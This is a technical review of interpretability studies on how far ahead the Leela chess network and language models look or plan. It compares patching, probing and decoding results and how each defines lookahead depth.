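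Cruz notes that in many of the plots, the effect of patching the remaining squares, which serve as the control, jumps at the last layer. The jump usually comes from the square of the move that Leela prefers on the corrupted board, because patching that square so late brings in a high score for that move. A report of the margin over the control therefore has to give the layer as well as the offset.

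A reader who required a strong effect would report an offset of 4 for favourable sets such as 11223, and 2 for a typical puzzle in the original dataset, because the large average effect occurs at that offset. In the abstract's wording, these would be "up to five moves ahead" and "up to three".

Seven moves is also the furthest look-ahead the experiment could have detected, since no puzzle in the dataset was longer. The shrinking effects suggest that there is little look-ahead beyond the seventh move, but the experiment could not test this.

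The abstract also claims that Leela can process information about "board states up to seven moves ahead", which describes what Leela looks ahead to as well as how far. The patching and probing experiments concern only the single square where a piece will land. The full position after seven moves contains much more information, including where every other piece stands.

### The missing opponent

As with the second move, patching the square of the opponent's fourth move has no significant direct effect, even when no other move lands there. But probes can decode both squares. In set 12345, where no two moves share a square, Cruz trained probes that find both players' moves with high accuracy, generally doing best at layer 13. Accuracy falls for moves further ahead, except that the opponent's fourth move is harder to predict than the player's fifth.

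The causal profile therefore has gaps where the decodability profile has at most a dip. Offset 2 passes, offset 3 fails and offset 4 passes, at least in the favourable sets. If the small seventh-move effect counts, the causal depth is 6 when we take the largest offset that passes, but still 0 when we stop at the first failure.

Leela does look ahead, because disrupting its next turn clearly changes its present move, so a lookahead of zero would be wrong. A lookahead of six would be misleading, because readers would take it to mean that Leela follows every move in between, and the patching results don't show this for the opponent's moves.

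The obviousness of the opponent's replies, which Jenner and colleagues offered as one possible reason, doesn't fully explain why those moves would have no effect. It could explain why the network needs little computation to find a reply, but not why it could do without the reply, because an obvious reply can still be essential. In the running puzzle, the rook gives mate only because Black's pawn has left the h-file to capture the knight.

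Their other suggestion is that hiding the opponent's best reply wouldn't make the first move look any worse. The same reasoning applies to the fourth and sixth moves, since a player is never worse off when the opponent overlooks something. It predicts a gap at every opponent turn, which fits the results so far. It works less well in puzzles like the running example, where the opponent's reply makes the player's next move possible.

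Cruz suggests that Leela encodes the opponent's moves less directly and uses them in subtler ways. The difficulty of decoding the fourth move fits this, as does another test by Jenner and colleagues. In puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, they found that cutting L12H12's link from the third move's square to the second's had even less effect than cutting its link from the third's to the first's. Information about the third move therefore seems to reach the first move's square without passing through the second's. But Cruz's explanation is hard to test until someone specifies where the indirectly encoded information is.

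The corrupted boards may also be part of the problem, since patching only detects differences between two boards. In the running puzzle, a pawn on h6 stops the mate, but Black still answers the knight move by capturing on g6. Any information Leela stores about that capture is probably similar in both runs, so patching it would change little even if the network relied on it heavily. A fairer test would use corrupted boards where the opponent's best reply is different. Until someone runs that test, the gap is only weak evidence that Leela ignores the replies.

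A simple way to avoid the gap is to count only the player's own moves. The third, fifth and seventh moves then become one, two and three turns ahead, and both rules can give a depth of 3 wherever all three effects pass. This count matches what the experiments measured and seems better than either 6 or 0. However, it hides the fact that half the evidence, on the opponent's moves, is missing. Looking ahead in chess normally means working out what the opponent will do, and counting only the player's own turns doesn't show whether Leela does that.

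### Two lines at once

All of these tests follow a single line of play. Cruz also looked for puzzles in which Leela does not clearly favor either of two lines, to see whether disrupting one helps the other.

A puzzle qualified only if Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and was then at least 70% confident of the second and third moves in each line. One line had to be the puzzle's correct solution, and it could not end in checkmate, since Leela seems to treat mates differently. The two first moves and the two third moves had to land on four different squares. The corrupted board also had to work for both lines, so that it didn't favour one of them from the start. Of 4,062,423 puzzles, about 600 met these conditions, and the four sets with published patching curves contain 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles.

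We call the two lines A and B. Patching the square of B's first move strongly raises the log odds of A's first move, and vice versa. The way Leela scores moves nearly guarantees this. More interestingly, patching the square of B's *third* move often raises the log odds of A's first move too. Something about where line B leads affects the choice between the two lines.

But A can also rise simply because B falls. Suppose A and B each have 48% and all other moves together have 4%. If patching lowers the network's raw score for B by 1 and leaves every other score alone, A rises from 48% to 69%. Its log odds go up by about 0.88, although its own score hasn't changed. Comparing A with a third legal move would avoid this, since the ratio of their probabilities doesn't depend on B.

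Jenner described to Filan an informal test with two winning moves. This test avoids the problem in another way, because it measured Leela's estimate of its winning chances instead of its move probabilities.

The attention heads show little evidence that the network compares the two lines. In the two-line puzzles, L12H12 carries information from A's third move to A's first and from B's third to B's first, but no significant information between the lines. The network could be working out each line separately and comparing them only in the final step, which turns scores into probabilities.

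Cruz did find some crossing between lines in a few handmade puzzles with two ways to force mate in two. The Lichess collection contained no suitable examples, so Leela may never have trained on positions like these, and it sometimes played neither mate. I would not put much weight on these results.

A depth figure can't show whether Leela follows one line or both, because both lines in this experiment end at the third move and the causal depth is 2 either way. A conventional engine has to trade depth for breadth, since following more moves leaves less computing time for each one. The same could be true of a network with a fixed number of layers and attention heads. If so, a network that follows one line to the seventh move is not necessarily looking ahead more than one that follows five lines to the third, although its depth figure would be three times as large.

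## When Leela looks ahead but plays another move

Jenner and colleagues tested only puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests on what they call forgotten puzzles, which Leela fails even though one of its earlier layers ranks the winning move first. These puzzles help distinguish what a network computes from what it plays.

### Reading a move from every layer

Sandmann and colleagues adapted a method called the logit lens to find out which move ranks highest at an earlier layer. In all later layers, they switch off attention and the feed-forward step, which processes each square on its own. They then pass the activations to the output stage that normally follows the last layer. The resulting move probabilities are good enough to play chess with. In a tournament between the layers, the network rated about 990 when cut off after layer 5, 1670 after the second-to-last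 layer and 2268 when complete.

In one forgotten puzzle, the winning move is a rook sacrifice on g4. Its probability stays above 61% from layer 4 to the second-to-last layer, peaking at 88%. The last layer lowers it to 12% and assigns 40% to a rook check that sacrifices no material.

A puzzle counts as forgotten if the correct first move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues also required the full network to give each of the player's later moves more than 50% probability, given the moves before it, so that Leela can follow the winning line once it has begun. They found 8,648 such puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solves under similar filters. In 87% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68% Leela plays a quiet move instead of the correct one.

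A correct move at an intermediate layer doesn't show that the network calculated anything. The early layers favour captures, and 78% of the forgotten solutions begin with one. In another of the paper's examples, the winning queen sacrifice already has a probability of 63% after the first layer, long before the layers with the look-ahead heads. That puzzle is also barely forgotten, since the final output gives the sacrifice 35.99% and a pawn move 36.12%. With 15 layers to choose from, some puzzles will count as forgotten because a simple preference happened to match the right move.

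### The same tests on forgotten puzzles

Patching, ablation and probing all give results similar to those on solved puzzles. In the middle and late layers, patching the third move's target square lowers the log odds of the correct move more than patching other squares does. When the line has later moves too, the published curve uses the larger effect, so we can't tell from the curve whether the influence comes from the third move or a later one.

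One weight in head L12H12 links the third move's square to the first's. Cutting it reduces the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles, and in 62% of puzzles this has a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 weights together. The probe finds the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles, and the random-network baseline is also lower on forgotten puzzles. Leela doesn't choose the right first move in these puzzles, so the experimenters have to give the probe that move's target square.

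The causal effects are somewhat smaller than on solved puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to the correct move's lower starting probability, which leaves it less room to fall. Log odds can fall without limit, but in the paper's examples the full network rarely gives any legal move much less than 0.2%. A drop to 0.2% lowers the log odds by about 4.5 for a move that starts at 16%, and by about 7.6 for one that starts at 80%. The corrupted boards may also contribute. For forgotten puzzles, a corruption only has to lower the log odds by 1, while for solved puzzles it has to push the move's probability below 10%, which is usually a much bigger drop.

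### Testing one puzzle at a time

Because the effects vary so much between puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues also test each puzzle separately. They count look-ahead as present if patching the third move's square lowers the correct move's log odds in the final output by more than the 95th percentile of the drops caused by the same patch on a random square. Of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles suitable for patching, 85.9% pass.

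A random square passes this test 5% of the time by construction. If the third move's square were no more important than any other, about 280 puzzles would pass, but about 4,800 did.

But unlike a random square, the third move's square often lies next to the enemy king or holds a piece under attack, and such squares probably matter to Leela's choice whether or not it looks ahead. The threshold is also fairly low, since about three of the 61 other squares would exceed it on an average board. The original experiments instead compared the third move's square with the most influential of those 61. A fairer control might be a square that the player could plausibly move to next but doesn't in the winning line. Until someone tries that, 85.9% is better read as the share of puzzles in which the third move's square matters than as the share in which Leela looks ahead.

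Presence in this sense doesn't mean that the earlier layers needed look-ahead to find the move. To estimate how often they did, Sandmann and colleagues took the 2,068 puzzles that pass the test and have the correct move ranked first at the second-to-last layer. They cut the L12H12 link and checked whether the move lost its lead at that layer:

| What they cut | Correct move loses first place | Its log odds fall by more than 1 |
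|---|---|---|
| L12H12 link from third move to first | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| All 4,095 other weights in L12H12 | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| Only the largest other weight in L12H12 | 5.8% | 1.4% |

They call this a lower bound because information about the third move can reach the first move's square by other routes. For example, when they also cut the corresponding link in a second head, L13H3, the share of puzzles where the move loses first place rises from 29.9% to 44.4%.

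The bound also needs a correction in the other direction. The correct move often leads only narrowly at this layer, with a median probability of 39%, so even cuts unrelated to look-ahead can put another move ahead. Subtracting the larger control leaves about 20% of puzzles in which the L12H12 link seems to determine whether the correct move leads.

### One puzzle, two depths

The lens gives Leela two outputs to measure, one from the second-to-last layer and one from the last. They disagree in both directions:

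| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Correct move ranks first at second-to-last layer | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| Correct move ranks first at last layer | 0% | 100% |
| Its median probability at second-to-last layer | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Its median probability at last layer | 15.9% | 79.5% |

The 0% and 100% figures are true by definition. The other figures show that the last layer usually helps, because with it Leela assigns a much higher probability to the right move in the larger group.

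If we define causal depth by whether disturbing a future move changes the top-ranked move, the depth is 2 at the second-to-last layer. Cutting the link from the third move there changes the top-ranked move in 29.9% of the selected puzzles, well above the controls. At the last layer, the correct move doesn't rank first, so no intervention can remove it from first place, and the depth for the same puzzles is 0. If we use log odds instead, the depth is 2 at the last layer too, because the correct move still has some probability and patching the third move's square reduces it.

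The right layer to examine depends on the question. Only the last layer determines what Leela plays, and the output stage wasn't trained to read the layer before it. But an experimenter who wants to know what the network can compute would miss a lot by looking only at puzzles where the two layers agree.

Sandmann and colleagues think the late layers override the solution because they favour safe play. They estimated a direction in the activations that makes Leela give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations the opposite way just before the last layer. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had solved before.

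This is good evidence that a preference for safety can decide these puzzles, but weaker evidence that steering uncovers a solution look-ahead had already found. With the same steering, Leela also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that it had not solved at any layer, so steering may work partly by making Leela play bolder moves, which are often correct in puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the safety directions simply encode captures, checks and sacrifices, and found that this explains only part of the directions' effect.

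### An objection from composed problems

Leela gets forgotten puzzles wrong, but the internal tests still find look-ahead in them. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a post by p.b. (2024) on the discussion forum LessWrong, instead uses Leela's outputs to question whether it searches internally. Having previously argued that Leela might recognise patterns several moves long, p.b. proposed a behavioural test. If Leela picks the first move of a mating line because it has found the mate, its separate estimate of the game's outcome should show that it is winning.

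The test used chess problems composed for difficulty and beauty, which differ from the positions Leela trained on. After filtering, 1,895 had exactly one winning move, and 1,274 of these were forced mates in fewer than ten moves. Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895. It did better on longer mates than on shorter ones, whereas human solvers find longer ones harder. Its estimated chance of winning was about 40% on the mates it solved and 30% on those it didn't, whatever their length. Even on solved problems, the estimate fell to almost zero when White had far fewer pieces than Black.

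p.b. concluded that calculation plays no substantial part in Leela's puzzle-solving, though the post concedes that the results also fit a mixture of mostly pattern recognition and occasional look-ahead. One of the researchers behind the original look-ahead paper replied that many of these problems are probably too hard for Leela, which gets the first move right partly by luck because the move looks natural. The original study had discarded puzzles like that by using a weaker network. p.b. answered that such a filter would invite the complaint that the puzzles had been chosen to make networks fail. The researcher accepted that look-ahead may account for only a small part of Leela's strength but didn't think these results ruled out more.

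Sandmann and colleagues later measured Leela's estimated chance of winning on puzzles filtered with the weaker network, though not as a reply. It averages 63.0% when Leela solves the puzzle and 21.6% when it forgets the solution. This gap of 41 percentage points is much larger than p.b.'s 10, as you'd expect if the reply is right about the filter. The comparison is imperfect, because p.b.'s unsolved problems include many that no layer would have solved.

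They also found that Leela's estimated chance of winning from a position is close to the average of its estimates after each legal move, weighted by how likely it is to play that move. On forgotten puzzles, the estimate is 21.6% and the weighted average is 23.0%. Suppose Leela gives a mating move a 40% probability and spreads the rest over losing moves. Its estimated chance of winning would then be about 40%, even if it rates the position after the mating move as completely won. A moderate estimate is therefore poor evidence that Leela missed the mate.

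### Solving rates by mate depth

Two more recent papers, *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) and *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), tested a larger Leela network, BT4, on puzzles from real games. BT4 played without search in both, and both found the opposite trend to p.b.'s. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski count a puzzle as solved only if every move the network chooses keeps the forced mate.

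| Puzzle | Offset of the mating move | Miłosz and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mate in 1 | 0 | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Mate in 2 | 2 | 98.8% | 97.0% |
| Mate in 3 | 4 | 92.6% | 89.0% |
| Mate in 4 | 6 | 77.2% | 77.6% |
| Mate in 5 | 8 | 58.0% | 70.7% |

The two results for mate in five differ by almost 13 points, although the network is the same. Miłosz and colleagues kept only puzzles whose forced mate is exactly five moves long, and note that the Lichess category also includes longer ones. Longer mates would normally lower the score, so the difference probably comes more from how the puzzles were scored or chosen.

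Part of the decline comes from the scoring rule, because a longer mate gives the network more chances to make a mistake. We can roughly remove this effect by estimating how often BT4 finds the first move. After a correct first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four, and BT4 solves 77.2% of mate-in-four puzzles. If the resulting positions are as hard as those puzzles, BT4 finds the first move of a mate in five about 75% of the time (58.0 divided by 77.2). The same calculation gives 83% for mate in four, 94% for mate in three and 99% for mate in two. So the first move seems to get harder to find as the mate gets longer.

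A lookahead depth read from this curve would depend on the choice of problems. Taking the longest mate that BT4 solves more than half the time would give an offset of 8. The same rule could give an offset as high as 16 on p.b.'s composed problems, where Leela did better on longer mates, since a mate in nine ends there. By comparison, the effect in Cruz's internal tests is already faint at offset 6.

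A network can solve puzzles that are deeper than it looks ahead, because it doesn't have to work out the whole line at the start. It gets the new position after every move, and by the fifth move a mate in five has become a mate in one. A network that looks only as far as its own next turn could solve the puzzle if it has also learned which attacks tend to succeed. Solving deep puzzles is therefore weak evidence of how far ahead a network looks.

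Training can also move the curve without any sign that the network looks further ahead. Miłosz and colleagues let BT4 play against itself for about 2,000 training steps, and its score on mate in four rose from 77% to 81%. In the newly solved puzzles, the original network had ranked the winning move second or third. Training didn't fix any puzzle in which the original network had given the solution a probability below about 5%. They didn't measure look-ahead inside the network, but a change in how it ranks moves it already favoured would be enough to explain the gain.

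Failing a deep puzzle is also weak evidence against an estimate of how far the network looks ahead. In 71% of BT4's failures, the winning move ranks second, so the network may have most of what it needs to find it. Some failures have nothing to do with distance. Lin and colleagues describe a position where a queen capture is immediate checkmate (offset 0), yet BT4 gives it a probability of 28.8% and prefers a pawn capture at 35.8%. When they remove one of White's own pawns, which plays no part in the mate, the probability of the queen capture rises to 91.7%. Silencing a component that detects that pawn, with the pawn still on the board, has almost the same effect.

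A depth figure of 6 also means only that the seventh move affects the choice in some positions, so failures in other positions don't contradict it. They would count against the stronger claim that Leela reliably uses what lies six steps ahead. Testing that claim would require running the patching test on the deep puzzles, both solved and failed, and checking whether the later moves have a stronger effect in the ones the network solves.

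## Ordinary text: how many tokens ahead can be decoded

Ordinary text can reasonably continue in many ways, so researchers can't know in advance which future words to look for, as they can with the best moves in a chess puzzle. Instead, they usually let a language model continue the text, then test whether its activations at an earlier point predict the words it wrote.

### Four tokens from one position

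In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) made an early measurement of how much the activations from one layer at one token reveal about the next four tokens. They studied GPT-J, which has six billion parameters and 28 layers. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J continues with "New York City". It produces "New" from the activations at "in", so "New" has offset 0, "York" offset 1 and "City" offset 2. Pal and colleagues number the four tokens from N = 0 to N = 3, so their N is the offset and the largest offset they tested is 3.

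Their simplest decoder is a linear probe that predicts "York" from the activations at "in". For their other decoders, they transplant those activations into a second run of GPT-J on an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and check whether the output is now about New York. A generic prompt may not bring out the information well, so they also trained a prompt for each layer, made of ten artificial tokens that they adjusted until the transplanted activations reproduced the original continuation as closely as possible.

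At layer 14, the trained prompt predicts the token at offset 1 correctly about 49% of the time, compared with about 25% for the linear probes and 20% for the generic prompts. These are averages of the published results for short and long tokens, weighted by how common each is. The baseline, a bigram model that predicts only from how often one token follows another, scores 20.1%.

Accuracy falls slowly after that. On names that span several tokens, the trained prompt scores 44% at offset 1, 42% at offset 2 and 37% at offset 3, which Pal and colleagues describe as similar to or slightly below its accuracy on all text. The method partly explains the slow decline. When the trained prompt has to predict "City", GPT-J receives the real words "New" and "York" along with the transplanted activations, and those words make "City" fairly easy to guess. A fairer baseline would keep the trained prompt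 and the real words but leave out the transplanted activations.

The linear probes have no such help, and they beat the bigram model by only about five percentage points. If the required margin over the bigram model were ten points, GPT-J's decodability depth would be at least 1 when measured with the trained prompt and less than 1 when measured with the linear probes. Neither method can establish a depth greater than 1, because the bigram baseline covers only offset 1.

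Pal and colleagues kept only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, so the test text was also easier than average. Even among these positions, accuracy at offset 1 rose from 26% when GPT-J gave its next token less than 30% probability to 95% when that probability was above 90%.

Some of the information seems to come from the activations. The trained prompt works best on the last layer for offset 0, but on the middle layers for later offsets. The real words in between help equally whichever layer the activations come from, so they can't explain this difference.

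### Prepared in advance or left over

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why the activations at "in" would contain information about "York". The first is pre-caching. In a language model, later positions can use activations from earlier ones, so during training an error on a later token also adjusts the computation at earlier tokens. The model may therefore learn to compute things at "in" that don't help it predict "New" but will help it later. The second explanation, called breadcrumbs, is that whatever helps to predict "New" also happens to be useful for predicting "York".

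To separate the two, they trained models "myopically" by blocking the training signal from later errors to earlier positions. A myopic model can still read its earlier activations, but training never shaped them for later use. If it predicts text as well as a normal model, pre-caching can't be contributing much.

They first checked that the method detects pre-caching in an artificial task that rewards it. The model reads a series of random numbers. Usually it only has to repeat the current number, but occasionally it has to add up a sine function of each of the previous ten. A two-layer network does much better if it computes each sine when the number arrives. In the hardest version, the sum comes up only 1% of the time, so about 90% of the sines are never needed. The normal model still learned to compute them in advance, and its error was 0.096. The myopic model's error was 1.10, not much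 better than the 1.26 for always answering zero.

The results for real text were very different. Wu and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models, with 124 million parameters, on passages of 64 tokens:

| Model | Prediction error (cross-entropy) |
|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Sees only the current token | 5.33 |

The myopic model gets about 94% of the normal model's benefit from earlier text. Wu and colleagues also trained a model that reads earlier activations from the normal model but is trained only to predict the immediate next token. Its error was 3.26, so preparing for later tokens reduces the normal model's accuracy on the next token very little.

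Wu and colleagues tested Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and found that the gap between normal and myopic training grows with model size. These models had been trained normally before the myopic training began, so part of the gap may come from having to unlearn that earlier training. Today's leading models are far larger, and the trend suggests that they do more pre-caching than GPT-2, though these results are not enough to estimate how much more.

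Neither explanation gives a number of tokens, but the difference between them affects what such a number means. In Leela, information about the rook move changes the choice of the present move, but pre-cached information in a language model may not affect the present token, because the model stores it for a later one. A language model could therefore have a decodability depth of several tokens and a causal depth of 0.

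### The eighth token

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) is mainly about rhyme, but it includes a control on general text. Ma and Rui had three open models continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large collection of mixed text. They then trained linear probes on the models' activations to predict the token k places after the current one. These probes give less help than the trained prompt Pal and colleagues used. At k = 1 the target is the token the model is about to produce, so k = 8 is offset 7. A probe is counted as correct if the true token is among its top five guesses. The baseline uses only how common each token is.

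In ordinary text, probe accuracy falls with every increase in distance. At k = 8 (offset 7), the probes do no better than the token-frequency baseline at any layer of any of the three models. Each accuracy comes from about 21,000 test tokens and is precise to about half a percentage point, so noise is unlikely to be masking a sizeable effect.

The probes could still be missing some information about later tokens. The 200 test passages contain about 21,000 tokens, so the other 1,000 passages, used for training, should contain roughly 105,000. These model families have vocabularies of over 100,000 tokens, so many tokens would have appeared in training once or never, and a probe can't learn to predict a token it has never seen. The test also counts a prediction as correct only if the token appears at the exact offset. If a model is about to mention a hospital but adds an adjective first, "hospital"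 moves from offset 7 to offset 8, and a probe that predicted it for offset 7 is marked wrong. This will happen more often for tokens further ahead.

### What "5+ tokens" measures in ParaScopes

Comparing meanings instead of exact tokens avoids the problem of position. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, took the activations of Llama-3.2-3B at the break between two paragraphs and tried to reconstruct the next paragraph from them. One of their decoders transplants the activations into a copy of the model with a blank prompt and lets it write. The other is a linear map from the activations to a vector that a separate network turns into text. They then scored how similar each reconstruction was to the real paragraph, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning:

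| Reconstruction | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Blank prompt, no activations | 0.20 |
| Transplanted activations | 0.43 |
| Blank prompt plus the first five real tokens | 0.50 |
| Linear map | 0.55 |
| Model given the whole preceding text | 0.82 |

Their main result, that they can decode the equivalent of "5+ tokens of future context", comes from this comparison. It means that the activations reveal about as much about the paragraph as its first five tokens (offsets 0 to 4) do, not that anyone decoded the token at offset 4 or 5. The activations might reveal only that the paragraph is about kidney disease, which would make the reconstruction similar to the original throughout without determining the word at any particular offset.

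The number of tokens the activations are worth also depends on what counts as similar. Pochinkov and colleagues had another language model grade the reconstructions. The linear map got the general subject right in 76% of cases, compared with 51% for a model that saw the first ten real tokens. But only 3% of its reconstructions shared moderately specific details with the original, compared with 17% for a model that saw the first five. The activations are therefore worth more than ten tokens for recovering the subject, but fewer than five for recovering details.

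Some of this information may concern only the next token. The transplanted activations include the last layer's, which largely determine the first word, and a first word like "Polycystic" makes the words after it much easier to predict.

In another experiment with Gemma-2-9B, Pochinkov and colleagues tested when the next topic becomes decodable. They used pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture, and transplanted activations from up to ten tokens either side of the break. Averaged over 20 pairs, similarity to the second topic was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They conclude that the model is "relatively myopic". If it were preparing the second paragraph while finishing the first, this method would probably have detected more of the second topic before the break.

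### Mutual information, step by step

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, whose path-finding models came up at the start, avoid training a probe to predict future tokens. They measure how much information the model's early computation shares with its later states:

1. Run the model on the opening of a text and save the activations from every layer except the last. Together these are the prefix computation.
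2. Let the model continue, and save the last-layer activations that produce each new token. Call these the decision state at offset $\tau$, where $\tau = 0$ is the first new token.
3. Train a compression network to replace each prefix computation with one code from a short list, and another to do the same for the decision states. This is necessary because the raw activations contain far too many numbers to compare directly.
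4. Count how often each prefix code occurs together with each decision code across many texts.
5. From the counts, calculate the mutual information, which is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(Z_{\text{prefix}}; Z_\tau) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

6. Divide by the largest value found at any offset in the same experiment, so that the highest point of the curve is 1.

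Suppose there are two prefix codes and two decision codes, all equally common. The mutual information is one bit if each prefix code always occurs with its own decision code, and zero if the two are unrelated. If each prefix code occurs with its usual decision code 80% of the time, the mutual information is about 0.28 bits, so a fairly reliable association can still give a low score.

On sentences from an artificial grammar, the normalised value is highest at offset 0 and falls to about a fifth of that by offset 10. On the path-finding task, it stays high across the intermediate nodes (offsets 1 and 2 in the short version, 1 to 4 in the long one). Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that how far ahead a model plans depends on the task. They didn't run this test on natural text, so the grammar is only a stand-in for it.

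The two curves are harder to compare than they look because step 6 scales each one relative to its own maximum. A flat curve could be flat at a low level, so the path-finding model may not hold more information about offset 4 than the grammar model does. The measure also doesn't distinguish a model that has already worked out the path from one that stores the prompt's list of connections and works out each node when it gets there. Either could show shared information between the prefix and later states. Running the same calculation on the prompt, without the model's activations, would help to show how much the model had added.

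The studies count in different ways, but most of the counts convert to offsets:

| Study | Its own count | Offset | Result there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | N = 3 | 3 | 37% correct on names, given the real tokens in between |
| Ma and Rui | k = 8 | 7 | No better than token frequencies |
| Pochinkov and colleagues | "5+ tokens" | None | As similar to the real paragraph as a text written from its first five tokens |
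| Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, grammar | τ = 10 | 10 | A fifth of the value at offset 0 |
| Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, long paths | τ = 4 | 4 | Still high relative to that task's maximum |

### A predictable future without a plan

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives a simple reason not to equate decoding with planning. Suppose a model prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. After it prints 4, its activations must contain something like "the last number was 4", because it needs this to print 6. A probe can learn to read the 4 and add the right amount to get the number at offset 1 (8), offset 5 (16) or any later offset. The decodability depth is therefore unlimited, even though the model only adds two at each step.

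Ordinary text has many milder cases, such as numbered lists, legal boilerplate and famous quotations. This may partly explain why Pal and colleagues decoded later tokens best where GPT-J was most confident. A baseline of token frequencies doesn't remove the problem, because the number 16 is rare in most text but completely predictable in this sequence.

Hanna and Ameisen therefore set two conditions for planning. The model must represent a later word in a way that causes it to produce that word (forward planning), and the same representation must shape the words in between so that they lead up to the later word (backward planning). In their example, a model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This meets the first condition but probably not the second, because the model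 would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

### Planning a whole response

The most ambitious claim from decoding is that a language model plans much of its answer as soon as it has read the question. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, trained small probes on a model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything, to predict six properties of the response:

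- its length
- the number of steps in a maths solution
- which animal appears in a story
- which multiple-choice option the model picks after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard question is correct
- whether its verdict on a factual statement matches the truth

The probes beat chance on all six properties, some of which depend on text far beyond the eighth token. The properties have no single offset, so this result doesn't measure how many tokens ahead can be decoded.

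Dong and colleagues found that probes trained on one set of maths problems or stories still work on a different set, though less well, which is evidence that they haven't just learned quirks of one dataset. Using larger probes stops improving accuracy at 128 hidden units or fewer, which suggests that the probes aren't doing the difficult computation themselves. The chosen animal and the multiple-choice answer are easiest to decode in later layers, which suggests that the model computes something beyond what is in the input. Within each model family, larger models give better results on the properties tested. When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, the models do much worse than the probes.

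This is good evidence that the activations contain accessible information about the whole response. It is weaker evidence of planning, because a prompt can predict a response without any planning, just as 4 predicts 16. Hard maths problems usually need more steps, so a probe that detects difficulty will predict the number of steps even if the model works out each one only when it reaches it. Likewise, a probe for correct answers may detect only that a question is obscure. Transfer between datasets doesn't rule this out, since hard problems need more steps in both. The models' poor estimates of their own response length could mean either that they have a plan they can't report or that they have no plan and the probe is picking up a correlation. Dong and colleagues leave open whether these representations influence the response.

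In an appendix, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the experiment for one of the six properties, the animal, using 1,000 children's stories. They gave a model the first sentence of each story and asked for one more sentence that introduces an animal. They kept the four most common animals and trained a probe to predict the animal from the last token of the prompt. The original finding held up on Llama-3-8B, which Dong and colleagues had also used. The probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 on a measure of accuracy where guessing would score about 0.25.

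They then took pairs of prompts that had led to different animals, such as a fox and an owl. While the model continued the fox prompt, they replaced its activations at the last token, in every layer, with those from the owl prompt. If the information the probe reads there determines the animal, the model should now write about an owl. The model switched to the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases for every model tested, and in most cases the original animal stayed.

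Even these few switches may not be evidence of a plan. The patch changed the animal to something else in up to 30% of cases. If it only disturbed the model and made it output one of the other three common animals at random, about a third of the changes would match the second prompt by chance.

Hanna and Ameisen add that the sentences don't seem to prepare for a particular animal. In one example, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage. Many other animals could be small and curious, so a model could write those words first and select "fox" only when it reached the noun.

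The reply is convincing about the last token of the prompt, but it doesn't show that the model has no plan for the animal. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that the patch worked better on Llama-3-8B than on the other models, and that several representations might jointly determine the animal, in which case changing only some of them would have little effect. The patch left the rest of the fox prompt unchanged, so the model could still attend to it while generating text. They also didn't test the other five properties, such as length, where a plan may be more useful than for choosing an animal.

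Patching more of the prompt wouldn't settle the matter by itself. If an experimenter replaced the activations at every token and layer, the model would write about the owl, but only because it would in effect be answering the owl prompt.

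## Rhymes and articles: the same models, different verdicts

In rhyming verse, unlike ordinary text, researchers can partly predict a later word. If the first line of a couplet ends in "grab it", the second should end in something like "rabbit" or "habit". A language model could choose that word before starting the second line and write the line to lead up to it, or it could write most of the line first and pick a rhyme only at the end.

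In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested this on the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To see what Haiku represented before it wrote that line, they trained an auxiliary network that re-expresses its activations as a long list of features. Only a few features are active on any one token, and each ideally responds to a single concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the newline token at the end of the first line. Haiku produces "His" from that token, so if every word is one token, "rabbit" has offset 6.

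When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features on the newline, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The middle of the line changed along with the ending, because "like a starving" suits an animal but not a habit. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

This is good evidence of planning in the poems where it works. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they couldn't tell whether Haiku had no plan in the others or their method had missed it. Haiku is also a closed model, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) add in *What's the Plan?* that the study used few examples and did not analyse the activations on the last word of the first line.

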